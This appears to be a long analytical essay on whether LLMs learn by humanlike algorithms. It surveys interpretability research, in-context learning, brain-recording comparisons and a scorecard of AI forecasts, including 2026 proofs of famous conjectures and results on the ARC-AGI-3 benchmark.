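*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that monthly training on successful coding sessions would improve a model's general knowledge of how things work (its world model), but that the model would still start each job without knowledge of the current situation (the world state). Faster updates would help, but a model that never stops changing has no fixed version for evaluators to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that evaluators now test a fixed version, and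 that their results stay valid until the next update.

Byrnes said that a closed loop of LLMs couldn't invent new concepts. A commenter mentioned a new system that improved at mathematics by training on its own proofs. Byrnes replied that the system relied on Lean to check those proofs, while people did mathematics for thousands of years without a proof checker. He didn't argue the point further. Mathematicians did have other ways to catch mistakes, including each other, so the system's need for a checker isn't a decisive objection. But Lean can only confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions. It can't assess which new definitions are worth having, so training only on proofs that pass doesn't directly reward a model for producing good ones.

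## Which algorithms have been found inside trained models

The training code doesn't show what procedure a network will learn, so researchers have to study the trained network. They mostly use two tools. A *probe* is a small model trained to read some fact, such as the sum of two numbers, from the network's activations. If a probe works, the activations contain that information, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use an *intervention*, which means changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected.

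### Adding by going round a circle

The best-understood case is a tiny transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this one-layer network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and worked out how it answered the rest.

The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It represents the angle by its sine and cosine, and combines the angles of the two numbers using

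cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This is the same as turning by the first angle and then by the second. The angle returns to its start after 113 steps, so the network never has to divide. It then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is almost a full turn. The network therefore adds up the scores at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5, and the answer that is off by 8 gets

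0.998 − 0.990 + 0.819 + 0.986 − 0.418 ≈ 1.4

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this in several ways. The weights and activations rose and fell at these frequencies, and 433 of the 512 feed-forward neurons closely followed a formula that used only one of them. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. That drop would be very surprising if the network relied on some other method.

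The network first memorised the training pairs and failed on new ones. Over the next 8,000 passes through the data, it gradually built the rotation method, with no visible improvement on new pairs, and only then dropped the memorised answers. The researchers credit weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, because rotation needs smaller weights than memorisation. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never generalised. The same network and data can therefore produce a lookup table or a general method, depending on a setting unrelated to arithmetic. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which other settings also changed the method a network learned.

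*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime turn multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. Earlier researchers missed this because they used a mathematical tool suited to addition, which made the networks' method look much messier. When researchers report that a network has no neat algorithm, they may not have looked for the right one.

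### Rules of thumb in larger models

LLMs learn arithmetic as a tiny part of learning to predict text, and their methods look less tidy. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four LLMs, including two sizes of Llama 3. The smaller Llama answers "226 − 68 =" using about 200 important neurons in each of its later layers. One neuron responds when the result is between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern, and together they make 158 the most likely answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

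The researchers could sort 91% of the important neurons into types like these. Switching off every neuron of one type lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. In Pythia, another of the models, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so the model doesn't seem to have used a more general method earlier in training.

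In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using a mixture of rough and exact steps. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school.

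The memorised fact is narrow, but Claude uses it in many places. The same internal feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

Llama 3.1 8B provides even better evidence of reuse. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months as a circle and could have answered by going halfway round. The same 28 neurons in one layer do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. These neurons also work with circles, but theirs repeat after numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, which puts 14 at positions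 0, 4 and 4. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes this account as compelling but incomplete, because the researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to control the answer.

Nikankin and colleagues could call a neuron that responds when a sum ends in 4 a rule of thumb, while Feucht and colleagues could call it part of a general method. Both descriptions can be right, and it is more useful to ask how far the method extends. Llama uses it for tasks as different as weekdays and plain sums, so it hasn't just memorised cases. But most of its mistakes came when the answer went past the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December", and it couldn't do arithmetic modulo 12 when asked directly. All of these studies looked at answers given without written working. A model that writes out a long addition digit by digit may be following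 a more general method than it uses in any single pass through the network.

### Plans and intermediate results

An LLM writes one token at a time, but it can prepare for later ones. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. Adding a planned word to 25 other poems made the line end with that word 70% of the time. However, they found planned words in only about half the poems they looked at, and their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

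In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found planning of this kind in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In one test, they removed the last word from the second line of a couplet and asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first. The models chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line were already making that rhyme more likely. This shows that a next-token predictor can do some planning, but only about ten words ahead in the case of a rhyme.

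Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a more general mechanism. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

which is the average effect of a small change in that layer's activations on the final layer, now or later in the text. This gave them an internal pattern for each word that Claude might go on to say. When Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" became active, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language, the continent and the currency.

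These patterns make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. Without the active ones, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. A model that had only been pretrained also had such patterns. So text prediction can produce a shared store of intermediate results that many parts of the network use, which is hard to describe as a collection of special cases.

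*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports reproducing the main claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. According to *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that open models don't show the clear division into input, workspace and output layers that Anthropic described. This is a problem for Anthropic's comparison with the brain, but it doesn't explain away the spider experiment.

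### What reinforcement learning changes inside

Researchers can also look inside models to test whether reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities a model already has. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, trained probes to detect reasoning mistakes at 13 points during RLVR. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a flawed example above a sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. The scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, which suggests that the model didn't get better at representing mistakes internally. The only big change was at the final answer. But this training raised accuracy on single attempts only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement for an internal change to explain.

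*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about small models trained on logic problems with reinforcement learning. The training changed which features dominated the middle layers, but it neither added nor removed information about any of the seven concepts tested. The paper notes that its method would miss a procedure that a model builds temporarily while writing out its reasoning. This is a serious limitation, because one would expect a new procedure from RLVR to appear there.

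A third result counts against pure sharpening. If sharpening were the whole effect, researchers should be able to get it without training, for example by squaring the probability of each answer and rescaling. An answer with a probability of 0.6 and a single rival at 0.4 would go up to

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.69

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried a method of this kind on Qwen3-4B, and it did not consistently reproduce the gain on the AIME mathematics competition. The paper attributes the gain to a few decisions that the base model would not make. This experiment is more informative than a probe because it tests what causes the improvement. But those decisions could still be choices between methods the model had already learned.

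Scores can also rise because a model recalls memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studies models that improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness, and traces the improvement to layers that retrieve such answers.

### A board and a street map

Othello is a board game in which players capture discs by turning them over. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million lists of random legal moves, without showing it the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal about once in 10,000 times. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, versus about 26% for an untrained network.

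The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe read one disc as the other colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. So it had a model of the board and used it to choose moves. A later analysis, which Nikankin and colleagues cite, found that this model is made up of many heuristics. "World model" and "bag of heuristics" can therefore describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail.

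In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a very different result with transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models suggested a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, but they often failed two other tests. If two routes to the same destination have reached the same junction, a model should accept the same continuations for both, and if they have reached different junctions, it should accept some continuation for only one. When the researchers drew the street map that the models' directions implied, it included streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets. Forcing detours at only 1% of turns cut one model's success rate from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

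Good predictions didn't guarantee a coherent map because a model can often predict the next step without tracking the current position. In Connect Four, each of the seven columns holds six discs. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random can't make an illegal move in the first six turns, because no column can be full yet. In Manhattan, a model that has learned common sequences of turns will rarely make mistakes on the usual routes, so an error elsewhere in its map hardly affects the loss.

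Models trained on more varied data did better on these tests. A model trained on random journeys passed many more of them than one trained on the shortest routes and coped better with detours, though its map also contained impossible streets. When Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to Othello, the network trained on random games did almost perfectly and one trained on championship games did badly. Experts and taxi drivers avoid most of the situations that would reveal a bad map, so records of their behaviour contain few of them. Sutton would say that an agent should explore those situations for itself, but none of these networks explored anything, and one still learned a nearly perfect representation of the board from records of random games.

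### Learning algorithms inside the network

The program in the weights can itself be a learning algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that attention can do gradient descent. In 2022, Shivam Garg and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs, using a different random linear function for each sequence. With its weights frozen, the network could then predict the outputs of a new function almost as well as least squares, the standard statistical method. Akyürek and colleagues found that shallow networks behaved like a single step of gradient descent, while deeper ones behaved like an exact solution. So training by gradient descent can produce a network that learns by a different algorithm.

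Other researchers describe learning from context as Bayesian inference, which weighs each explanation by how well it fits the evidence. Suppose that half of the sequences in the training data come from a fair coin and half from one that lands heads 90% of the time. After three heads in a row, the best prediction is

P(biased coin) = 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.5³) ≈ 0.85
P(heads next) = (0.85 × 0.9) + (0.15 × 0.5) ≈ 0.84

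These probabilities give the lowest average loss, so training favours weights that produce them. Again, what the network learns depends on the variety of its training problems. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues found that a transformer trained on too few regression problems only identified which of those problems it had been given. A transformer trained on many thousands of different problems could solve new ones.

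It's less clear that LLMs do either of these things. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues found that the order of examples affects LLMs differently when they learn from the examples in context than when they are trained on them by gradient descent. Sewon Min and colleagues found that giving an LLM examples with random labels often hardly hurt its accuracy. A learner that relied on the labels would have learned nonsense, so the LLM must mostly have used the examples to identify what kind of task it had.

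Fabian Falck and colleagues tested the Bayesian account with a rule that every Bayesian predictor obeys in a case like the coin. If the predictor makes up the next toss according to its own probabilities, its prediction for the toss after that should stay the same on average. In the example, the prediction rises to 0.865 after another head and falls to 0.715 after a tail:

(0.84 × 0.865) + (0.16 × 0.715) ≈ 0.84

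The LLMs tested broke this rule, though they may still do something roughly Bayesian. The clean results come from small networks trained only on regression problems. Even those results show only that a network can fit a few numbers, which is much less than learning a new subject.

### What brain recordings can show

Some researchers compare LLMs with brains directly. They record a person's brain activity during a story, give the same text to an LLM, and fit a linear formula

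ŷ = Wh

where h is the model's activations and ŷ is the predicted brain activity. They then test the formula on text that they didn't use to fit it. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models in this way. On some datasets, the best predicted nearly all the variation that wasn't noise, and models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better. Ariel Goldstein and colleagues used electrodes in the brains of nine patients and found signs of the next word before the patients heard it. This is good evidence that people predict words as they listen.

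The close match is less impressive than it looks. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed some of the same data in 2024. The usual split put neighbouring sentences in both the fitting and test sets, and with that split a trivial measure of closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the LLMs did. With a stricter split, the length and position of a sentence and the fixed meanings of its words accounted for most of the match. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth found that activations from translation models also predict brain activity well, so a match doesn't show that the brain is trained to predict the next word.

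Even if a model and a brain represented something in the same way, they could use different algorithms. A brain might represent the months as a circle, as Llama does, but answer questions by moving around the circle, whereas Llama adds ordinary numbers. The same caution applies to Anthropic's workspace, which is named after a theory of how the brain shares information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper, points out that the brain's version is supposed to use feedback loops, which a transformer doesn't have within a forward pass.

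These comparisons are even less relevant to Byrnes's claim, which is mainly about how the cortex learns. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found that a GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child hears in ten years, matched brain recordings nearly as well as models trained on far more. Since the match barely improves with more training, it can't reveal most of what separates GPT-2 from current LLMs, let alone what separates LLMs from people. To compare the learning algorithms, researchers would have to observe how the connections in a person's brain change during learning, which no scanner can show.

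## How the predictions of each view have fared

Both sides of the debate over whether people and LLMs learn by different algorithms have made predictions that can be checked. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. He said a model trained only on text would therefore never learn this, even if it was "GPT-5000". By the end of that year, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text, could answer questions about such situations.

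LeCun's later predictions are harder to check. In January 2025 he predicted that the LLM approach would last another three to five years, or until at least 2028. 杨 reports that in November 2026 LeCun still said text alone would never produce human-level AI. Even if he is right, it may not matter much, because the leading developers no longer train on text alone.

Marcus made some of his most testable predictions in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a bet on five things that AI would be unable to do in 2029. One was turning ordinary written proofs into a form a computer can check. AI systems now write millions of lines of such proofs, although *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper showing that one of OpenAI's computer-checked proofs doesn't follow the written proof published with it. Marcus could ask for more faithful translation, but he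 will probably lose this item before 2029. His prediction that AI will be unable to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen looks much safer.

Forecasts of rapid progress have failed too. In April 2024, Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months and essentially all of it within a year. Neither forecast came true on time, though AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. When the *AI 2027* team graded their forecasts for 2025, they found that the things they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

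Even people who expected fast progress were too cautious about mathematics. In 2022, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad by the end of 2025, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave 8%. LLMs reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let P(x) be the number of primes up to x, and Li(x) a standard estimate of that number. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards

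|P(x) − Li(x)| < √x ln x / 8π

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, so the estimate for that range can be off by at most about 1.1 million.

In the summer of 2026, somebody at Anthropic told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at proving the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude failed but made progress on a related problem, raising the minimum share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic said it didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

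On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof in the 2040s, and they later moved their estimate to around 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Some of those forecasts were out of date, but Claude did no better. When asked, it gave such an effort a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 40 days.

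The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov invented in 1969 for an easier version of the problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To limit how many solutions an equation has, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every one of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeated ones. If each solution is a root five times over, there can be at most

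100 / 5 = 20 solutions

Mathematicians find repeated roots by differentiating the polynomial, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he was trying to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the right comparison with the real problem. This led them to theta lifts, a known tool that turns one highly symmetric function into another. They chained theta lifts together, with each lift playing the role of one repetition of a root. Claude suggested that a sum of length X needed a chain of √X lifts, so a sum of a million terms would need 1,000. Alpöge thought this would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

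So human guidance contributed a good deal. Torres, summarising a report in Quanta Magazine, contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which took a single prompt. The last stretch took only 41 days by Alpöge's timeline, which starts on October 6 with a related result from OpenAI.

The argument ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out in words, so Alpöge published only a version in the proof-checking language Lean, with about 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after they had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that another full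 check also found no errors. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter.

Mathematicians can't yet say whether the proof contains a new concept. Tao's first impression, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was that it used the full power of recent work in two large areas of number theory. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Both descriptions suggest an extraordinary combination of known ideas. But *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, but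 it still relies on 13 steps that it doesn't prove. The Lean version proves them, but nobody has yet put those proofs into ordinary mathematical language.

The long chain of theta lifts is the best candidate for a new concept. If number theorists start using such chains on their own problems, it will be hard to deny that Claude helped invent something.

The result best fits the view that LLMs and reinforcement learning can go far beyond what people have written, though hardly anyone who held that view expected it in 2026. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, calls it a huge surprise, and not only to commentators like Marcus. Byrnes can still explain it, because he thinks LLMs are very good at using concepts already in their training data. But his explanation now has to cover a problem that the people who knew those concepts best had failed to solve.

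### Other conjectures

On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the same equations: "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment."

Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, gives the size of the search. An unreleased OpenAI model ran as 10,000 agents for 88 hours, and they wrote 130 billion tokens:

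130 × 10^9 / 10,000 = 13 million tokens per agent

Patel estimates that one person thinking full time would need 4,000 years to think that much. Brown, who works on such systems at OpenAI, told him that splitting the work among agents is less efficient than letting one agent think for longer, but avoids years of waiting. So the model searched a lot, but each agent reasoned about what to try, which is nothing like the blind search Byrnes had in mind.

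The related work on fluids extends human ideas. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a proof, with significant help from AI, that several fluid equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) called it a remarkable achievement that pushed an existing approach further. The approach is to keep adding small, rapid ripples to a flow, where the slower motion amplifies each ripple until it dominates the flow. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach, but could make it work only with a less smooth force. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster removed the outside force for Navier–Stokes, and Tao says they followed one of the routes that experts had expected to work.

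The Jacobian conjecture needed a different kind of discovery. It concerns rules made of polynomials that turn one point into another, such as

F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

The rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches small areas. Here it is

(1 × 1) − (2y × 0) = 1

which is the same everywhere. The rule can also be undone, because (u, v) always came from (u − v², v). The conjecture, from 1939, says that whenever the determinant is a constant other than zero, the rule can be undone in this way. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. As 杨 notes, it is very short.

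Anybody can check such a counterexample by working out a determinant and finding two points that the rule sends to the same place. Finding it is much harder. Three cubic polynomials in three variables have 60 coefficients between them, so even if every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1 there are

3^60 ≈ 4 × 10^28 possible rules

Terence Tao wrote that brute force was highly unlikely to have made the discovery. The model must have narrowed the search, as Chollet thinks a neural network should. But the discovery is a single object made from polynomials that every mathematician knows, so it doesn't show that the model invented a concept.

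OpenAI's models also settled three other famous problems. In May, one disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, and the company had a Lean version of the proof the next day. The result implies the third, the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. People first proved the three-dimensional case in 2025, in a 127-page paper.

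The third problem was how fast a computer can multiply two large n-by-n matrices. In November, OpenAI released a proof that the number of operations grows as n^2.25, and that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Leaving out constant factors, for n = 10,000:

The school method: 10,000^3 = 10^12
The best human method: 10,000^2.37 ≈ 3 × 10^9
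The new limit: 10,000^2.25 = 10^9

Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a model that only repeated what experts believe would have tried to prove the wrong answer. This is good evidence for Sutskever's and Yudkowsky's argument that training on human text doesn't limit a model to human conclusions, although much of the result is probably due to reinforcement learning.

### New concepts and Zahavy's "jump"

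In March 2026, before any of these results, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. He thought this fitted his view that LLMs get real understanding almost entirely from training and fall back on familiar concepts when a problem needs new ones.

Nothing since then clearly refutes him, but his claim is now weaker evidence of a missing algorithm. Most human theorems don't introduce a new frame either, and mathematicians often find the right concept years after the first proof, when someone works out a better proof. McBurnett quotes Tao's argument that mathematics should reward this work of digesting proofs more. LLMs have begun to help with it. Sernau's proof, which is 200 times shorter, is an example, though shortening a proof is not the same as explaining it. Benson-Tilsen's similar prediction about mathematical concepts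 still stands, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is now the main challenge to it.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks LLMs can't invent new concepts. In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), he uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Running a program to see what it outputs is deduction, and writing a function that passes a set of tests is induction. Abduction is guessing an explanation for something surprising. He says LLMs have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of abduction.

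Zahavy's example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Newton's theory of gravity had passed almost every test by 1907. For instance, it treats the mass that makes an object heavy as equal to the mass that makes it hard to push, and experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. The only known failure was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit. A system that looked for the simplest summary of the data would have had little reason to replace Newton's theory. Einstein instead imagined being in a closed lift. If it accelerates upwards through empty space, a dropped apple falls to the floor just as it would on Earth, so the person inside can't tell acceleration from gravity. Zahavy thinks AI needs realistic simulations of the physical world to have ideas like this. He accepts that an LLM could plausibly work out the consequences if somebody gave it Einstein's assumptions.

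Zahavy's historical example is less decisive than it looks. Einstein was also trying to reconcile Newton's gravity, which acts instantly, with special relativity, which says that nothing can travel faster than light. A system looking for one short theory to replace these two contradictory ones would have had much to gain, even with few new observations. A case from 1907 also can't show what an LLM is structurally unable to do. Testing that would take an experiment like the one Hassabis suggested, in which a capable model is trained only on the knowledge of the time.

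Zahavy's argument is consistent with LLMs writing long proofs, which he counts as deduction. The Jacobian counterexample is harder to reconcile with it. One of his definitions of abduction is to start from a rule and a result and infer a case that would produce the result. Fable's task was much like that, since it had to find a polynomial map with a nonzero constant Jacobian determinant and no inverse. Zahavy could answer that he means new axioms, and no LLM has produced any that physicists have adopted. That requirement is fair, but very few people have produced such axioms either.

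### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet has tested his views more openly than most critics, by publishing puzzles that he expected LLMs to fail. In December 2024, he predicted that OpenAI's o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and in May 2025 it scored 3%. He also said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

François Chollet and his colleagues keep inventing tests that are easy for people but hard for AI, and AI systems are catching up faster each time. They took about five years to catch up on the first ARC puzzles, which came out in 2019. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% on it by November 2026. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, came out in March 2026. At the time, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard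 setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

The games test whether a player can learn on the spot, and later levels build on what earlier ones teach. The score also depends on efficiency. For each completed level it is roughly

(actions the human benchmark needed / actions the AI needed)²

A model that finishes a level with ten times as many actions as the benchmark scores 1% on it, so the models that scored below 1% in March may have solved more than one level in a hundred. Similarly, Astra could have scored 70.3% by failing about 30% of the levels, or by finishing them all with 19% more actions than the benchmark (1/1.19² ≈ 0.70).

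The two setups differ in how much of its earlier reasoning Astra can keep, so the gap comes from memory. Astra could already work out the rules, but with only its notes it lost some of what it had learned. This gives some support to critics who say that notes are a poor substitute for learning. But the adapted setup also just stores information for the same frozen model, and Astra got a perfect score with it.

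Keeping and condensing past reasoning is useful for almost any long task, so it would be unfair to call the adapter a trick for this one test. The result goes against Chollet's original position that LLMs apply stored patterns and can't adapt to something new. It fits his later position that a model can search for programs in its chain of thought. It is easier to reconcile with Byrnes's view, because the games take hours at most and he is talking about learning that continues for years.

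A perfect score on these games doesn't mean that AI can learn any game. In late November, Erdil told Patel that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. This suggests that AI probably couldn't do so yet.

### Robots, cars and long projects

Erdil also predicted that in 2027 AI would control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That is a modest target for systems that can prove the Riemann hypothesis. LeCun's view that the physical world is much harder to predict than text best explains this contrast. Nobody has built a system that learns to drive from 50 hours of practice.

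People who think LLMs are enough can answer that robots have had much less training data, and that a robot can't attempt a task a million times overnight. If LeCun is right, robots should improve most when developers replace LLMs with models that predict the gist of a scene. If the problem is data, robots built on LLMs should keep improving as companies record more movement. Google already builds such robots by training a version of Gemini to produce actions as well as words. If one of them folds laundry at human speed in 2027, LeCun will have a harder time arguing that LLMs are a dead end.

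Language models are also weak at long projects. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, says of GPT-6 that "it can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". An editor has to learn what a particular employer likes, remember it for months and notice when a cut doesn't work. No program can check most of this. Critics such as Sutton and Byrnes expected this kind of failure. Patel gives much the same explanation, that the models lack basic abilities to learn, but he expects AI researchers, and later AI itself, to add them.

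OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks give a more exact picture. If a task of four to eight hours were simply two tasks of two to four hours in a row, with no chance to fix mistakes, squaring the success rate on the shorter tasks would give the rate on the longer ones:

October: 0.46² ≈ 21%, against an actual 35%
March: 0.23² ≈ 5%, against an actual 13%

The agents did better than this in both months, so they probably recover from some of their mistakes. The calculation is rough, because the categories are broad and researchers may choose different kinds of work for longer tasks. But it counts against LeCun's argument that errors must pile up until a long answer goes wrong. It also shows how far there is to go. At the rate implied by 35% for about six hours, an agent would complete a 40-hour project about

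0.35^(40/6) ≈ 0.1% of the time

without help, if longer projects are no easier to rescue than these.

The agents were also much worse at some kinds of task than others, and succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. In March, Byrnes said LLMs would be most likely to fail in peculiar private codebases that have many connected parts and aren't described anywhere on the internet. OpenAI's code for running its models probably fits that description well, so the 25% supports his prediction. It is harder for him to explain why the overall success rates doubled in seven months, unless the agents mostly improved at familiar kinds of work.

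### "No longer an LLM"

When a system built on an LLM succeeds, a critic can say that it is no longer an LLM, because its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, connected it to other software or ran thousands of copies. The success may be due to what they added.

| Result | What worked alongside the LLM | How much the addition explains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on ARC-AGI-3 | Software that kept and condensed its reasoning | Better memory, but none of the reasoning about the games |
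| Navier–Stokes | Thousands of copies, and Lean | More search and a reliable check, though the agents supplied the ideas |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Lean | Part of the central idea, the direction of the work and a reliable check |
| The Jacobian counterexample | People who worked with Fable | Unclear, but checking the answer needed only ordinary algebra |

Critics who credit a system's success to something added to the LLM have a fair point if they named the missing part in advance and the system fails without it. Marcus can say this about Lean and code interpreters, because he has called for symbolic tools for decades. GPT-5.4, for example, did far worse in Brainfuck when it couldn't write programs to do the work. Chollet can say it about search, which he was recommending before o3 existed. But the success of these additions would also mean that developers can get what LLMs lacked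 by training them further and giving them ordinary software, as many LLM enthusiasts expected.

Critics who exclude LLMs trained by reinforcement learning or given tools are retreating if their original claim covered those systems. LeCun called LLMs a dead end when labs were already building such systems, so he can't exclude them now. He recently explained that mathematics is easy for LLMs because it consists of predictable sequences, which would have been more convincing if he had said it before the results. His explanation also doesn't account for why nobody had found a predictable sequence that led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years.

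Byrnes can't use this reply for any of the results in the table, because he said in 2025 that LLMs would fall short even with better harnesses and further training. He made one exception in advance, for software that keeps updating a model's weights as it works. Such a system could become an expert in a new field without proving him wrong, but it would count against the view that the missing algorithm looks nothing like gradient descent on a transformer.
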